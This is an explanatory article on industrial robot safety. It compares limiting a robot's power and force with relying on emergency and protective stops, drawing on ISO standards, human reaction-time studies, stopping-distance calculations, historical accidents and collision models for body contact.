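# Limiting a robot's power and force instead of relying on the ability to stop it

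## Two ways to keep a robot from injuring people

A robot that works within reach of people can injure them by striking them or by squeezing them against something. Engineers can prevent this in two broad ways. They can make sure the robot stops before it does harm, or they can keep it too light, slow or weak to do harm even if nothing stops it. The second way is usually called power and force limiting. It allows contact between robot and person but keeps the force, pressure and energy of that contact below set limits. This is established practice in factories. Germany's accident insurers accept, in DGUV's *Collaborative robot systems* (2017), that force-limited robots can work without the usual fences and light curtains (rows of light beams that detect anyone who crosses them).

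Suppose a robot arm moves metal parts from a conveyor to a tray. A part slips, and a worker reaches in to straighten it just as the arm comes down towards the same spot.

Suppose first that the arm is heavy and fast, and the worker's safety depends on stopping it. A laser scanner beside the tray detects the hand, the controller brakes the motors, and the arm stops a few centimetres short. This protects the worker only if the scanner covers that corner of the tray, the controller reacts, the brakes hold, and all of this happens before the arm can reach the hand. If any of it goes wrong, the arm hits the hand with most or all of its speed. The panel also has an emergency stop button, but the worker would have to see the arm coming and press the button with the other hand.

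Now suppose that the arm is light, padded and slow, with weak motors, and that no sensor detects anything. The arm bumps the hand and pushes it aside, or pins it against the tray, but doesn't press hard enough to injure. The worker's safety doesn't depend on the arm stopping in time, because the arm's design limits the force of the contact. However, this arm cannot lift much or work fast. And if someone fits it with a blade, or has it carry parts with sharp edges, a push that was harmless before can cut.

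### Stops, contacts and limits

A person triggers an emergency stop by hand when something has gone wrong. The safety system triggers a protective stop by itself, for example when a sensor detects a person. The two are separate on ABB's IRC5 robot controller, and installers wire the presence sensors to the protective stop inputs, according to the manual's section *Protective stop and emergency stop*.

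Engineers also sort stops by what happens to the power. Schneider Electric's *What are the 3 stop categories according to EN60204-1?* lists the three categories, which come from the electrical standard for machinery. A category 0 stop cuts power at once. A category 1 stop brakes under power and then cuts it; on the ABB controller, the motors slow the arm and the drives lose power after about one second. A category 2 stop brakes and keeps the power on. According to iTeh Standards' *Safety of machinery*, an emergency stop has to be category 0 or 1, so it always ends with the power off. That suits an arm bolted to the floor but not a robot that needs power to stand.

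A protective stop works only as well as the safety functions it depends on. A safety function is a part of the control system with a rated reliability, whose failure would raise the risk of injury. In the first version of the scene, the scanner and braking are part of a safety function called speed and separation monitoring, which tracks the distance to a person and slows or stops the robot before contact.

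The technical specification ISO/TS 15066 (International Organization for Standardization, 2016) lists four methods for letting people and robots share a space: speed and separation monitoring, power and force limiting, hand guiding (a person leads the robot with a control device) and the safety-rated monitored stop (the robot holds still while someone is in the shared space). Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026) write in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction* that only power and force limiting takes physical contact into account.

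Once a method allows contact, the risk of injury depends heavily on the kind of contact. In transient contact, a short impact, the struck body part can move away. Quasi-static contact is a lasting push or squeeze, typically with the body part trapped. Haddadin, Albu-Schäffer and Hirzinger (2007), in *Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, showed how much the two can differ. They drove industrial robots into a mock-up of a crash-test dummy's head that was free to move. The head-injury score used in car testing stayed low even for a 2,350 kg robot at 3.7 metres per second. That score doesn't account for broken facial bones, which a heavy robot could cause at 0.5 to 1 metre per second in their simulations. When they simulated the same robot hitting a clamped head at 2 metres per second, the force on the upper jaw reached 23.6 kilonewtons, about 36 times what they assumed the bone could withstand.

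According to Fryman and Matthias (2012) in *Safety of Industrial Robots*, a robot's power and force can be limited by its inherent design, by safety-rated control, or by both. A limit built into the robot's body holds whatever the software commands, but a limit that depends on sensors and software holds only while they work.

Limiting force through the robot's control system still relies on a stop. Falco, Marvel and Norcross, at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, define power and force limiting as a function that makes a protective stop when a contact exceeds a force or pressure limit. The two ways of protecting the worker are therefore less separate in practice than in the scene above, although this stop comes after the arm has touched the person. It can end a squeeze, but it does little about a hard first blow. Haddadin and colleagues concluded that no collision detection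 was fast enough to soften a fast impact against a rigid part of the body such as the head. The worker's protection from that first blow depends on the arm's mass, speed and padding.

### The order of measures

ISO 12100, the basic safety standard for machine designers, sets the order in which they apply protections. Its draft revision, ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2025), keeps this order as a sequence of three steps. The designer starts with inherently safe design, which means changing the machine to remove or reduce a hazard rather than guarding against it. If that is not enough, the designer adds guards and protective devices, such as fences, light curtains and scanners. Information for users, such as warnings, training and operating procedures, comes last and may not replace the other two steps.

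The measures come in this order because features built into the machine are likely to keep working, whereas even well-designed safeguards can fail, people find ways around them, and users may not follow instructions. ISO (2003) gave the same reason in almost the same words, so the principle is not a response to modern robots. ISO's examples of inherently safe design include keeping the driving force low enough to be harmless and limiting the mass or speed of moving parts, which limits their kinetic energy. The light, weak arm in the scene is a direct application of these measures.

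ISO classes the emergency stop as a complementary measure, meaning an addition to other measures. *Safety of machinery* (ISO 13850, 2015), the standard for emergency stops, forbids designers to use it as a substitute for safeguards or other safety functions. ISO (1996) had already described it as a backup, for instance in case of failure.

Machine safety engineers do not accept that a machine is safe just because somebody can always switch it off. An emergency stop works only if a person notices the danger, has a button within reach and presses it before the harm is done, and the worker in the scene above probably manages none of this. ISO requires the stop to be available at all times and to override every other function, and nobody should have to weigh the consequences before pressing it. But having an emergency stop does not justify leaving out a guard.

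Force limits do not always rank above stops, however. A protective stop belongs to the second step, with the guards and protective devices, and so does a good part of power and force limiting. ISO's 2016 specification lists stopping, limiting forces and limiting speed together as ways for a protective measure to bring a hazard to a safe state. Only a limit built into the robot's construction clearly belongs to the first step. A force limit that depends on torque sensors and software can fail much as a scanner can, and there has to be a reason to prefer it other than its place in the order of steps.

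A robot with a force limit still needs to be able to stop. Under the same specification, people working with the robot must be able to halt it at any time with a single action, or have a clear way out of the shared space. If the control system detects a failure in its safety-related parts, it must trigger a protective stop, and the robot may move again only after a deliberate restart with the operator outside the shared space.

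ISO does allow a limit to replace a means of stopping in one case. Someone programming a robot from close by traditionally holds an enabling device, a switch that they must keep pressed for the robot to move. The maker may omit this switch if, according to the risk assessment, inherently safe design or safety-rated limits reduce the risk instead. If the robot relies on safety-rated limits, they must always be active and must be low enough for programming, troubleshooting and maintenance as well as normal work.

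### From fenced robots to collaborative applications

For most of the history of industrial robots, people were protected by being kept away from them. The early hydraulic machines were large and powerful, with simple and not very reliable controls. Fryman and Matthias, who worked in the US robot industry association and at ABB, write that the obvious answer was to cage the robots and let nobody near them. This worked as long as nobody had to go inside. The principle carried on when ISO published its first robot safety standard, ISO 10218, in 1992, with more attention to maintenance and setup. But fences take up floor space and cost money, and a task that needs manual work partway through is hard to automate behind one.

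According to Haddadin and colleagues, the 2006 edition of ISO 10218-1 allowed a robot to work with people if it met any one of three conditions: a speed of at most 0.25 metres per second at the flange that holds the tool, a maximum dynamic power of 80 watts, or a maximum static force of 150 newtons, roughly the weight of 15 kilograms. They objected that these limits were too restrictive and too uniform, and would take away much of robots' performance.

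The second half of that objection, that the rule is too lax, is the stronger one. Their crash tests do suggest that a free head can take an impact faster than 0.25 metres per second, at least from a light robot. But their clamping results suggest that a speed cap is not enough for heavy machines. As they read the rule, a two-tonne arm that kept to the speed cap qualified with no limit on its force, and a slow arm of that size can still crush a trapped hand. One set of limits for every robot, body part and kind of contact was bound to be too strict in some cases and too lax in others.

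In 2011 ISO revised ISO 10218-1 and added a second part on installing robots, with brief requirements for the four methods of sharing a space. Standards committees normally write down existing practice, but Fryman and Matthias admit that this one was developing the knowledge and the standard at the same time, and that the data on what the human body tolerates were "still very scant". ISO/TS 15066 followed in 2016 with separate force and pressure limits for each region of the body, based largely on tests of when people begin to feel pain. ISO expected these values to change in later editions.

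The contact limits have not changed so far. ISO published new editions of both parts of ISO 10218 in February 2025, after nearly eight years of work, according to The Robot Report's *ISO 10218 industrial robot safety standard receives major overhaul* (2025). The second part now includes most of the content of ISO/TS 15066, and Zanella and colleagues found that the contact limits went into an annex unchanged. Work on a successor, with new biomechanical thresholds for contact with robots and other moving machine parts, began in June 2025, according to *Collaborative Safety*, an entry in the project list of DIN, the German standards body. The 2011 edition of ISO 10218 remains in use for a while. In *Warning! Explicit Content* (2025), Nelson Shea, who led the committee's working group, expected it to be withdrawn in spring 2027.

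The 2025 revision also dropped the term "collaborative robot" from the second part of the standard, ISO's *Robotics* (2025). Only an application can now be collaborative, and an application includes the tool, the workpiece, the program and the supporting machinery as well as the arm. To show how risk varies, ISO compares a robot that handles a small, harmful load, such as a hot metal bolt, with one that handles a large, harmless load, such as a box of paper tissues. The bolt can burn someone however gently the arm moves. Zanella and colleagues connect the change to the danger that buyers believe a so-called cobot is inherently safe and then neglect the other protections.

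ISO still places limits on the robot itself. The new first part of its standard, *Robotics* (2025), divides robots into two classes with different requirements for their safety functions, and includes a test of the maximum force that a robot in the weaker class, Class I, can exert. According to The Robot Report, Class I arms must weigh at most 10 kilograms and push with no more than 50 newtons, among other conditions. Even a Class I arm becomes part of a collaborative application only after someone has assessed what it holds and where it works. The standard covers only workplaces that keep the public out, where the people near the robot are working adults, and it excludes service robots and consumer products.

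A designer who follows all of this still has to decide how much to rely on each kind of protection. Limits reduce the robot's strength and speed in every working cycle, including the many in which nobody is near. A robot that relies on stops keeps its full strength, but someone gets hurt if a stop comes late. When does limiting a robot protect people better than being able to stop it?

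## What has to go right for a stop to arrive in time

A stop protects someone only if several steps finish before the robot reaches them. A person has to notice the danger and decide to stop the robot, or a sensor has to detect the danger and trigger a stop. The signal then has to reach the robot's controller, and the brakes or motors have to bring the arm to rest. Until braking begins, the arm keeps moving at full speed.

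Safety sensors complete the first steps quickly because they only have to detect whether something has crossed a set boundary. Light curtains typically respond within a few hundredths of a second, and laser scanners in around a tenth. A person with an emergency stop button takes several times as long, and sometimes doesn't press it at all.

### How long a person takes

Helander, Karwan and Etherton (1987), in *A Model of Human Reaction Time to Dangerous Robot Arm Movements*, split a person's response into perceiving the movement, deciding whether it is dangerous and moving the hand to the button. Perception typically takes 50 to 200 milliseconds. For the hand they used Fitts' law, a formula from experimental psychology:

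T = I × log₂(D/S + 0.5)

D is the distance from the hand to the button, S is the size of the button, and I is a constant of about 70 to 120 milliseconds. With I at 100 milliseconds, a hand takes about 0.34 seconds to reach a 4-centimetre button 40 centimetres away, and about 0.16 seconds if the button is 10 centimetres away. Collins (1989), in *Experimental Evaluation of Emergency Stop Buttons on Hand-Held Teach Pendants*, timed twelve men who held a control unit while watching a robot. They took 0.11 to 0.17 seconds on average to move a hand to the button, which agrees with the shorter figure, and were quickest when the button was large and on the front of the unit.

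The decision is harder to time. Helander and colleagues treated it as a signal detection problem, in which the operator stops the robot only if a movement looks suspicious enough to cross some threshold. Stopping a robot that was working properly loses production. If operators feel pressure to keep the line moving, they may set the threshold too high and let a dangerous movement pass, however fast the stop button works.

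In a pilot experiment, nine men had to hit an emergency button whenever a robot arm overshot its target. At 15 centimetres per second, they reacted in about 0.4 seconds, and the arm ran on for 6 centimetres. At 45 centimetres per second, they reacted in about 0.25 seconds because the faster movement was easier to notice, but the arm ran on for 10.9 centimetres. These times are close to the best case, since the men had practised and were waiting for the fault.

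Surprise makes people slower and much less consistent. Helander and colleagues also describe a Japanese experiment by Sugimoto and others, in which people pressed a button to raise a robot arm and it came towards them instead. They took 0.53 seconds on average to halt it, but a slow response, two standard deviations above the average, took 1.42 seconds. In that time an arm moving at 14 centimetres per second covers about 20 centimetres, and someone programming a robot may have their face 20 to 30 centimetres from it. The early ISO rules capped speed at 25 centimetres per second, a limit Helander and colleagues called "clearly arbitrary". At that speed, the arm covers about 35 centimetres before a slow response halts it.

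People are slower still when they have work to do. In *Evaluation of Danger Perception Ability by Tactile Sense of the Aged*, Fukaya (1993) had people rest one hand on a small robot and press a stop button when they felt it start. They took 0.39 seconds with the other hand already on the button and 0.72 seconds with that hand elsewhere. When they were reading and had to wait two or three minutes for the robot to move, they took 0.92 seconds. When people had to rely on hearing the robot, they missed 30 per cent of its starts from half a metre away and 50 per cent from one and a half metres, in a room about as quiet as an office.

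In a second experiment, Fukaya used a larger robot and compared nine people aged 64 to 75 with four in their early twenties, all holding the button in their hand. Fukaya's benchmark was half a second, the time available to stop an arm approaching at 0.3 metres per second within 15 centimetres. When participants did simple sums while keeping a hand on the robot, a slow response (three standard deviations above the average) took 0.56 seconds in the younger group and 0.86 seconds in the older one. These figures are rough because there were so few participants, but Fukaya seems right to conclude that relying on people's reactions alone invites accidents and that a device should do the monitoring.

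All these participants knew that the robot was about to misbehave, but someone at work may not even recognise the danger. *Human Motor Reactions to Dangerous Motions in Robot Operations* (Helander and Karwan, 1987), a fuller report on the same project, describes experiments by Nagamachi in which students judged when it was safe to reach under a robot arm. They rated a pause of three or four seconds as completely safe, which Nagamachi thought would be a mistake in a real factory. When the students chose how close they could safely stand to an approaching arm, half came within 1.3 centimetres of the slowest one. Even experienced operators find it hard to tell whether a motionless robot has finished its work, has broken down or is waiting for the next step in its program.

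### How far the robot runs on

A robot's mass keeps it moving after the stop signal arrives. ABB's *Product specification* (2021) for the IRB 1200, a small arm that carries 7 kilograms, lists a stopping time of 0.23 seconds for a category 0 stop of the base joint from full speed. The joint turns another 36 degrees in that time, so the end of the arm travels about 0.44 metres when the arm is stretched to its full 0.7 metres.

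For the IRB 6760, which carries 200 kilograms, the same kind of stop takes 0.74 seconds, according to ABB's *Product specification* (2025). In that time the arm turns 47.8 degrees, which is about 2.7 metres of travel at its full reach of 3.2 metres. A gentler stop can take longer. ABB's *Product specification* (2021) for the IRB 760, which stacks loads of up to 450 kilograms, lists 0.75 seconds for a category 0 stop and 1.19 seconds for the gentler category 1 stop.

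These figures come from tests or calculations on one moving joint at a time. A stop can be longer or shorter when several joints are moving, and an arm that is accelerating when the stop signal arrives keeps accelerating briefly. ABB therefore requires the installer to test the stopping performance with the real load, speed and tools before the robot goes into production.

### The protective distance

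Speed and separation monitoring turns all these delays into a distance. If the person is closer than this protective distance, the robot can no longer be sure of stopping before they meet. ISO/TS 15066 calculates it as a sum of six terms, which *Human–Machine Differentiation in Speed and Separation Monitoring* sets out as follows:

S = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r

- S_h is how far the person travels before the robot is at rest.
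- S_r is how far the robot travels before it starts to brake.
- S_s is how far the robot travels while braking.
- C is the reach allowance, for how far a hand or arm can get into the monitored area before the sensor detects it.
- Z_d is the uncertainty in the person's measured position.
- Z_r is the uncertainty in the robot's position.

Suppose a person walks towards the robot at 1.6 metres per second while the robot moves towards them at 1 metre per second. The system takes 0.1 seconds to react, and the robot then takes 0.4 seconds to brake. The person walks for the whole 0.5 seconds and covers 0.8 metres. The robot covers 0.1 metres before it brakes. If it then slows evenly, its average speed while braking is 0.5 metres per second, so it covers another 0.2 metres. These three distances add up to 1.1 metres.

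The safe distance also includes allowances for uncertainty in the robot's position, uncertainty in the person's position, and the person's reach. *LiDAR-Based Maintenance of a Safe Distance between a Human and a Robot* puts the uncertainty in the robot's position at about 0.1 millimetres, small enough to ignore. The uncertainty in the person's position depends on the sensor and can be much larger. The reach allowance is often the largest of the three. With a scanner mounted near the floor, it can add about a metre, because someone can lean in and reach over the beam.

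In the example, most of the distance comes from the person's walking. The person keeps walking until the robot is at rest, so braking time matters a lot. The table varies the robot's speed and load but keeps the same person and 0.1-second reaction. It assumes that the brakes slow the robot at the same rate in the first three rows, and that a heavier load halves that rate in the last.

| Robot | Braking time | Person's travel | Robot before braking | Robot while braking | Total |
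|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 m/s | 0.1 s | 0.32 m | 0.03 m | 0.01 m | 0.36 m |
| 1 m/s | 0.4 s | 0.80 m | 0.10 m | 0.20 m | 1.10 m |
| 2 m/s | 0.8 s | 1.44 m | 0.20 m | 0.80 m | 2.44 m |
| 1 m/s, heavier load | 0.8 s | 1.44 m | 0.10 m | 0.40 m | 1.94 m |

Doubling the speed doubles the braking time and quadruples the braking distance, so the total distance more than doubles. For the 200-kilogram ABB robot at full speed and full reach, the same calculation gives roughly 4.6 metres before allowances. Few workstations have that much room, and a monitoring system usually slows the robot as someone approaches so that a shorter distance is enough. The stop then arrives in time partly because the system has already limited the robot's speed.

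The formula also shows why a hand-operated button is a poor substitute for a sensor. Fukaya measured a reaction time of 0.72 seconds for someone whose hand was not on the button. Using that instead of the example's 0.1 seconds raises the total from 1.1 to about 2.7 metres.

### When a step fails

The protective distance is enough only if every number used to calculate it is right. The reaction time has to be the worst case and has to allow for hardware faults, according to *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant Human–Robot Safety Framework*. Epson's *Stopping Time and Stopping Distance When Safeguard is Open* tells installers to allow for a single fault by adding half a second to the stopping time and assuming that each joint runs on until it hits its mechanical end stop. In the worked example, the protective distance would increase from 1.1 to 2.4 metres if the extra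 half second passed before the robot started to brake. If the stop signal never arrives, no distance is enough, so designers build safety circuits to stop the robot when the signal fails.

Sensors can also miss people who are behind a pillar, a pallet or the robot itself. *Integrating Occlusion Monitoring into Human Tracking for Robot Speed and Separation Monitoring* (Shackleford, Szabo and colleagues, 2012) adapts a system of several laser scanners to track hidden areas as well as visible people. A cautious system can treat a hidden area as occupied, but then the robot will slow down or stop even when the area is empty.

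Brakes wear out, and category 0 stops wear them faster because the brakes have to absorb the arm's motion. Yaskawa's *Stopping Angle And Time At The Emergency Stop* recommends checking once a year how far the arm travels before it stops. A safety distance that was long enough when the robot was new may be too short a few years later, or after someone fits a heavier tool. ABB's *New braking distance simulator improves safety and reduces robotic cell footprint* says that speed, payload and inertia can carry a robot out of its safety zone, sometimes by several metres.

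In two early deaths, nobody stopped the robot in time. *How Industrial Robot Safety Was Written In Blood* (Posch, 2026) describes one of them. In 1979, Robert Williams climbed into a storage rack at a Ford plant in Michigan to fetch parts by hand, and the arm of a one-ton transfer vehicle crushed him from behind. He had no chance to press a stop button, nobody else was there to press one, and half an hour passed before anyone found him.

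Kenji Urada, a maintenance worker in Japan, died in 1981 after climbing over a robot's safety fence. Unhooking the fence would have cut the robot's power. The robot pinned him, and his colleagues could not help because they didn't know how to turn it off, even though a working means of stopping it was a few steps away.

### A hand under a stopped robot

Automation World's *Collaborative Robot Safety* explains that speed and separation monitoring treats a moving robot as dangerous and a stationary one as safe. This assumption is reasonable while there is a gap between the robot and the person, but it does not hold once the robot has trapped someone.

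Suppose a robot arm has pinned a worker's hand against a tray when the stop begins. The arm will keep squeezing the hand after it stops, whether the brakes lock the joints (category 0) or the motors hold them in place (category 2). The gap between the arm and the tray may even be narrower than when the stop began, because the arm was still closing it while braking.

Flesh under pressure behaves roughly like a spring. In *Combining Speed and Separation Monitoring with Power and Force Limiting*, Lucci, Lacevic and colleagues use ISO/TS 15066's values for the upper arm, a stiffness of 30 newtons per millimetre and a force limit of 150 newtons for a lasting squeeze. On these figures, a robot reaches the limit after pressing in 5 millimetres. If it needs another 5 millimetres to stop, it holds the person with about 300 newtons, roughly the weight of 30 kilograms, until someone moves the robot.

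Somebody therefore has to move the robot, and pressing the emergency stop again won't do that. ISO 12100 covers the escape and rescue of trapped people separately from the emergency stop. The measures it lists include ways to move parts of the machine by hand after an emergency stop and to reverse some movements. The second part of ISO's 2025 robot standard covers laying out the workspace to prevent trapping, and sets requirements for moving the robot without drive power. The instruction handbook has to cover that procedure and emergencies in general.

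Moving a robot without power often means releasing its brakes, which can let a heavy arm sink further onto the person unless the rescuers support it first. Driving the arm away under power avoids that problem, but someone has to choose the right direction under stress. Helander and colleagues cite a Swedish study of fifteen robot accidents in which pushing the wrong controls was a common cause. A slow or clumsy rescue does less harm if the robot cannot squeeze hard.

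### What stopping does better

Some hazards don't depend on the robot's power or force. DGUV's *Industrial robots* (2015) lists parts that fly out of the machine and secondary hazards of the process such as lasers. Making a laser-welding arm lighter and weaker does not make its beam less harmful to the eyes. A protective stop at the cell door can shut down both the laser and the arm before anyone comes close. It can't stop a part that is already in the air, so a cell where parts can fly out also needs a solid guard.

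DGUV's accident figures also suggest that conventional protection has worked reasonably well. Accidents on industrial robots in Germany tended to fall between 2005 and 2012, while the number of installed robots rose from 126,000 to about 162,000. Accidents fell in other branches of industry too, so stops and fences cannot explain the whole decline. In some of the remaining accidents, people had bypassed the safeguards.

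The other advantage is output, because the robot keeps its full strength and speed while nobody is near. Companies can also use standard industrial robots, which *Collaborative Robot Safety* describes as an advantage because they face fewer restrictions on tools, speed and payload. According to *Vision and RTLS Safety Implementation in an Experimental Human—Robot Collaboration Scenario*, robots sold for collaborative work cost 50 to over 100 per cent more than conventional ones, and are slower and less precise. Where people only pass by now and then, a fast robot that slows down for them is probably the better choice.

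The advantage shrinks as people spend more time close to the robot. Lucci and colleagues use a simple version of the stopping rule, in which the robot's speed may not exceed its distance from the person divided by its stopping time. With a stopping time of half a second, a robot 1 metre away may approach at 2 metres per second, but one 10 centimetres away may approach at only 0.2 metres per second. The permitted speed falls to zero as the distance does. A force limit depends on what would happen at contact, so it permits the same speed at every distance. For a robot with an effective mass of 14 kilograms (the mass it presents at the point of contact) and a person's upper arm, they found that the force limit allowed a higher speed than the stopping rule at distances below about 13 centimetres. A worker who shares a tray with a robot all day may spend much of the shift within that distance,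 and a robot that relied only on stopping would stand still for much of that time.

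## From a tolerable force to a speed limit

An engineer setting up a force-limited robot starts from a force that a person can tolerate, but cannot simply program that force into the robot, because the force of a blow depends on what the arm hits and arises only on contact. The engineer can set the arm's speed in advance, though, and ISO/TS 15066 includes a simple collision model that converts a permitted force into a permitted speed. For most parts of the body, the force limit for contacts shorter than half a second is twice the limit for a lasting squeeze.

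### Two masses and a spring

The model, which Zanella and colleagues work through step by step, reduces the robot and the person to two blocks on a line with a spring between them. The blocks have masses m_R, the robot's effective mass at the point of contact, and m_H, the effective mass of the body part. The spring represents the flesh, and its stiffness k is the force needed to compress it by a given distance. The body part starts at rest and the robot arrives at speed v. If the person is moving too, v is the speed at which they approach each other.

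Once they touch, the spring slows the robot and pushes the body part away. The flesh keeps compressing for as long as the robot moves faster than the body part, so the compression is greatest when both move at the same speed. The force peaks at that moment too, because the force of a spring grows in proportion to its compression. The collision conserves momentum, which gives the shared speed:

v* = m_R·v / (m_R + m_H)

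The two blocks moving together have less kinetic energy than the robot had before the collision. The difference is now in the spring:

ΔK = ½·m_R·v² − ½·(m_R + m_H)·v*² = ½·μ·v²

Here μ = m_R·m_H / (m_R + m_H). Physicists call this the reduced mass, and it is always smaller than either of the two masses. A spring under a force F stores an energy of F²/2k. Setting ½·μ·v² equal to F²/2k gives the peak force, F = v·√(k·μ), and therefore the highest speed that keeps the force within its limit:

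v_max = F_max / √(k·μ)

Doubling the permitted force doubles the permitted speed. Stiffness and mass matter less because they are under a square root, so flesh that is four times as stiff only halves the permitted speed.

The same limit can take the form of an energy. Before contact, the robot may carry a kinetic energy of at most

K_max = (m_R + m_H)/m_H · F_max²/2k

This is more than the flesh can safely store, because some of the robot's energy goes into moving the body part.

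ISO/TS 15066 describes the collision as fully inelastic, meaning that the two bodies don't bounce apart and the tissue absorbs all the lost energy. Zanella and colleagues show that the speed limit doesn't depend on this assumption, because the force peaks before the bodies can separate.

### One arm, several contacts

The UR10e is a collaborative arm from the Danish company Universal Robots. Its moving parts weigh about 30 kilograms, and Svarny, Rozlivek and colleagues (2022), in *Effect of Active and Passive Protective Soft Skins on Collision Forces*, calculate its effective mass as 15 kilograms under the rule in ISO/TS 15066. For a blow to the chest, the standard sets a force limit of 280 newtons, a stiffness of 25 newtons per millimetre and a body mass of 40 kilograms. The reduced mass is 15 × 40 / 55, or 10.9 kilograms. With the stiffness in newtons per metre, the speed limit is 280 /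 √(25,000 × 10.9), or 0.54 metres per second. The table repeats the calculation for other contacts.

| Contact | Force limit | Stiffness | Body part's mass | Reduced mass | Speed limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest, free to move | 280 N | 25 N/mm | 40 kg | 10.9 kg | 0.54 m/s |
| Back, free to move | 420 N | 35 N/mm | 40 kg | 10.9 kg | 0.68 m/s |
| Hand, free to move | 280 N | 75 N/mm | 0.6 kg | 0.58 kg | 1.35 m/s |
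| Hand, trapped, short blow | 280 N | 75 N/mm | cannot move | 15 kg | 0.26 m/s |
| Hand, trapped, lasting squeeze | 140 N | 75 N/mm | cannot move | 15 kg | 0.13 m/s |

The hand is three times as stiff as the chest, yet the arm is allowed to hit a free hand two and a half times as fast, because the hand is so light that the arm pushes it along. At the speed limit for the chest, the arm carries about 2.2 joules, and 1.6 of them go into compressing the flesh. At the limit for a free hand, it carries 13.6 joules, but only about half a joule goes into compressing the hand. The hand is then moving at 1.3 metres per second or more and may strike something else. Zanella and colleagues warn about this secondary motion, which the peak force doesn't measure.

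The body masses in the standard reflect more than the weights of the body parts. A forearm weighs about 1.4 kilograms, but the standard assigns it 2 kilograms because part of the upper arm recoils with it. A thigh weighs about 9.8 kilograms, but the standard assigns it 75 kilograms, the weight of the whole body, because a standing person can't pull a leg away from a blow.

### When the body part cannot move away

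A hand caught between the arm and a tray cannot move away, which in the model is equivalent to giving the hand infinite mass. The reduced mass then equals the robot's effective mass, and all of the arm's kinetic energy goes into the flesh. The speed limit for a short blow falls from 1.35 to 0.26 metres per second. If the arm could also keep squeezing, the lower force limit of 140 newtons applies and the speed limit halves to 0.13 metres per second, a tenth of the limit for a free hand.

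Choosing the wrong row of the table is therefore dangerous. According to the model, an arm that hits a trapped hand at 1.35 metres per second would press on it with about 1,430 newtons, five times the limit.

Kirschner, Mansfeld and colleagues (2022) point out in *ISO/TS 15066* that the standard leaves room for this mistake. The standard describes transient contact as short and free, and quasi-static contact as trapped and lasting. A short blow to a trapped hand, after which the robot backs away, fits neither description. This case is common because modern collaborative arms often back away after a collision. Kirschner and colleagues calculated speed limits for four commercial arms under different readings of the text. The limits were 1.25 to 1.29 metres per second if they treated the trapped hand as free because the contact was short, and 0.28 to 0.40 if they gave the hand an infinite mass.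 They didn't test the higher speeds because they expected forces above 500 newtons, the most their measuring device could take. Zanella and colleagues recommend using the infinite mass wherever trapping is possible, which seems the only defensible choice.

The two cases also differ in how much a lighter robot helps. Reducing the UR10e's effective mass from 15 to 5 kilograms would raise its speed limit for a free hand only from 1.35 to 1.40 metres per second, and even an infinitely heavy robot could move at 1.32. For the lasting squeeze, the same reduction would raise the limit from 0.13 to 0.23 metres per second. The proportional gain for a free chest is between these two, with the limit rising from 0.54 to 0.84 metres per second. For an infinitely heavy robot, the chest limit would be 0.28.

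At a given speed, the force of an impact levels off as the robot's mass increases, which is why the head-injury scores in the crash tests described earlier stayed low even for a robot of more than two tonnes. Haddadin, Albu-Schäffer and Hirzinger (2009), in *Requirements for Safe Robots*, calculated that an effective mass of about 17 kilograms produces 90 per cent of the force that an infinitely heavy robot would exert on a free head. They compare being hit by a huge robot to running into a wall at the same speed.

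Svarny and colleagues saw the same contrast with an industrial robot weighing about 255 kilograms. The robot, without padding, struck a 5.3-kilogram device that was as stiff as a hand and free to slide. The force never exceeded 280 newtons at speeds up to 0.6 metres per second. When they fixed the device in place, the force in one direction passed 500 newtons at speeds above 0.3 metres per second, even though the robot now had padding that triggered a stop.

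An engineer who cannot rule out trapping, or who does not know which part of the body the robot might hit, has to use the lowest limit that could apply. For the Panda, a small arm made by Franka Emika, Zanella and colleagues put that limit at 0.10 metres per second, which is the limit for a trapped face. The same arm could average 1.77 metres per second if it could only hit a person's back and the back was free to move.

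### The first few milliseconds

The model also gives the time a robot has to react. A mass on a spring swings back and forth with a fixed period, and the greatest compression comes a quarter of a period after first contact:

t = (π/2)·√(μ/k)

A faster blow has a higher peak force but doesn't reach it any sooner, because speed doesn't appear in the formula for the time to peak. For the 15-kilogram effective mass, the force peaks after about 4 milliseconds against a free hand, 22 milliseconds against a trapped hand and 33 milliseconds against the chest.

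To lower the peak force, the robot has to detect the contact and lose much of its speed before the peak. The arm in the worked example for speed and separation monitoring needed 0.4 seconds to stop from 1 metre per second. Even if an arm with the same braking rate started to brake at the instant of contact, it would lose only about 0.01 metres per second before the force on a free hand peaked, and 0.08 metres per second before the force on a chest did.

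Haddadin and colleagues tested this in a series of impact experiments. In *Safety Evaluation of Physical Human-Robot Interaction via Crash-Testing* (2007), they drove a robot arm head-on into a dummy at the German Automobile Club's crash-test centre. The 14-kilogram arm, designed by the German Aerospace Center for working with people, had a torque sensor in every joint. In the head impacts, its effective mass was about 4 kilograms and it moved at up to 2 metres per second.

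At the top speed, the force on the head lasted only 6 to 10 milliseconds. It was practically over before the torque in the joints began to rise, so the joint sensors registered the blow too late. The researchers then avoided that delay by triggering the reaction with an accelerometer at the point of impact, in effect an ideally fast detector. The injury scores were still no lower than with no reaction. According to the 2009 paper by Haddadin and colleagues, the motors couldn't take the energy out of the arm quickly enough.

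Softer parts of the body leave a robot more time to react. *Collision Detection and Reaction* (Haddadin, Albu-Schäffer and colleagues, 2008) compared an arm that kept moving after a collision with one that stopped, went limp or backed away. The first target was a spring-mounted sled that roughly imitated a human arm. At 0.4 metres per second, the first peak in force passed in less than 25 milliseconds, and none of the reactions lowered it. The robot then hit a volunteer's outstretched arm at 1.5 metres per second. Again, the reactions did not reduce the first blow, although stopping or going limp ended the push that followed.

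The result was different when the robot hit the volunteer's chest. At 0.7 metres per second, the robot detected the contact within about 14 milliseconds. Its reaction kept the force below about 75 newtons and ended it within a tenth of a second. Without a reaction, the force would have exceeded 150 newtons. The researchers attributed the difference to the inertia of the upper body. The upper body doesn't jump away from the robot as a lighter body part does, so the contact lasts long enough for a reaction to limit the force.

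Later measurements suggest that trapping also gives the robot time to stop. Svarny and colleagues recorded 2,250 collisions, many with the robot covered in an air-filled skin that could trigger a stop at a touch of about 2 newtons. When the UR10e hit something free to move, the skin lowered the peak force by about 40 per cent whether or not its sensor was on, so the padding accounted for the whole reduction.

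Against a fixed target, the padding alone lowered the UR10e's peak force by only 6 per cent on average. Connecting the sensor to the robot's emergency stop lowered it by 56 per cent, but connecting it to the milder protective stop, as the maker recommends, lowered it by only 10 per cent. The robot reacted about as fast in both cases, so the difference came from how the arm stopped. After an emergency stop the arm stayed in place and kept squeezing the target, though with less than 140 newtons, while after a protective stop it generally bounced back.

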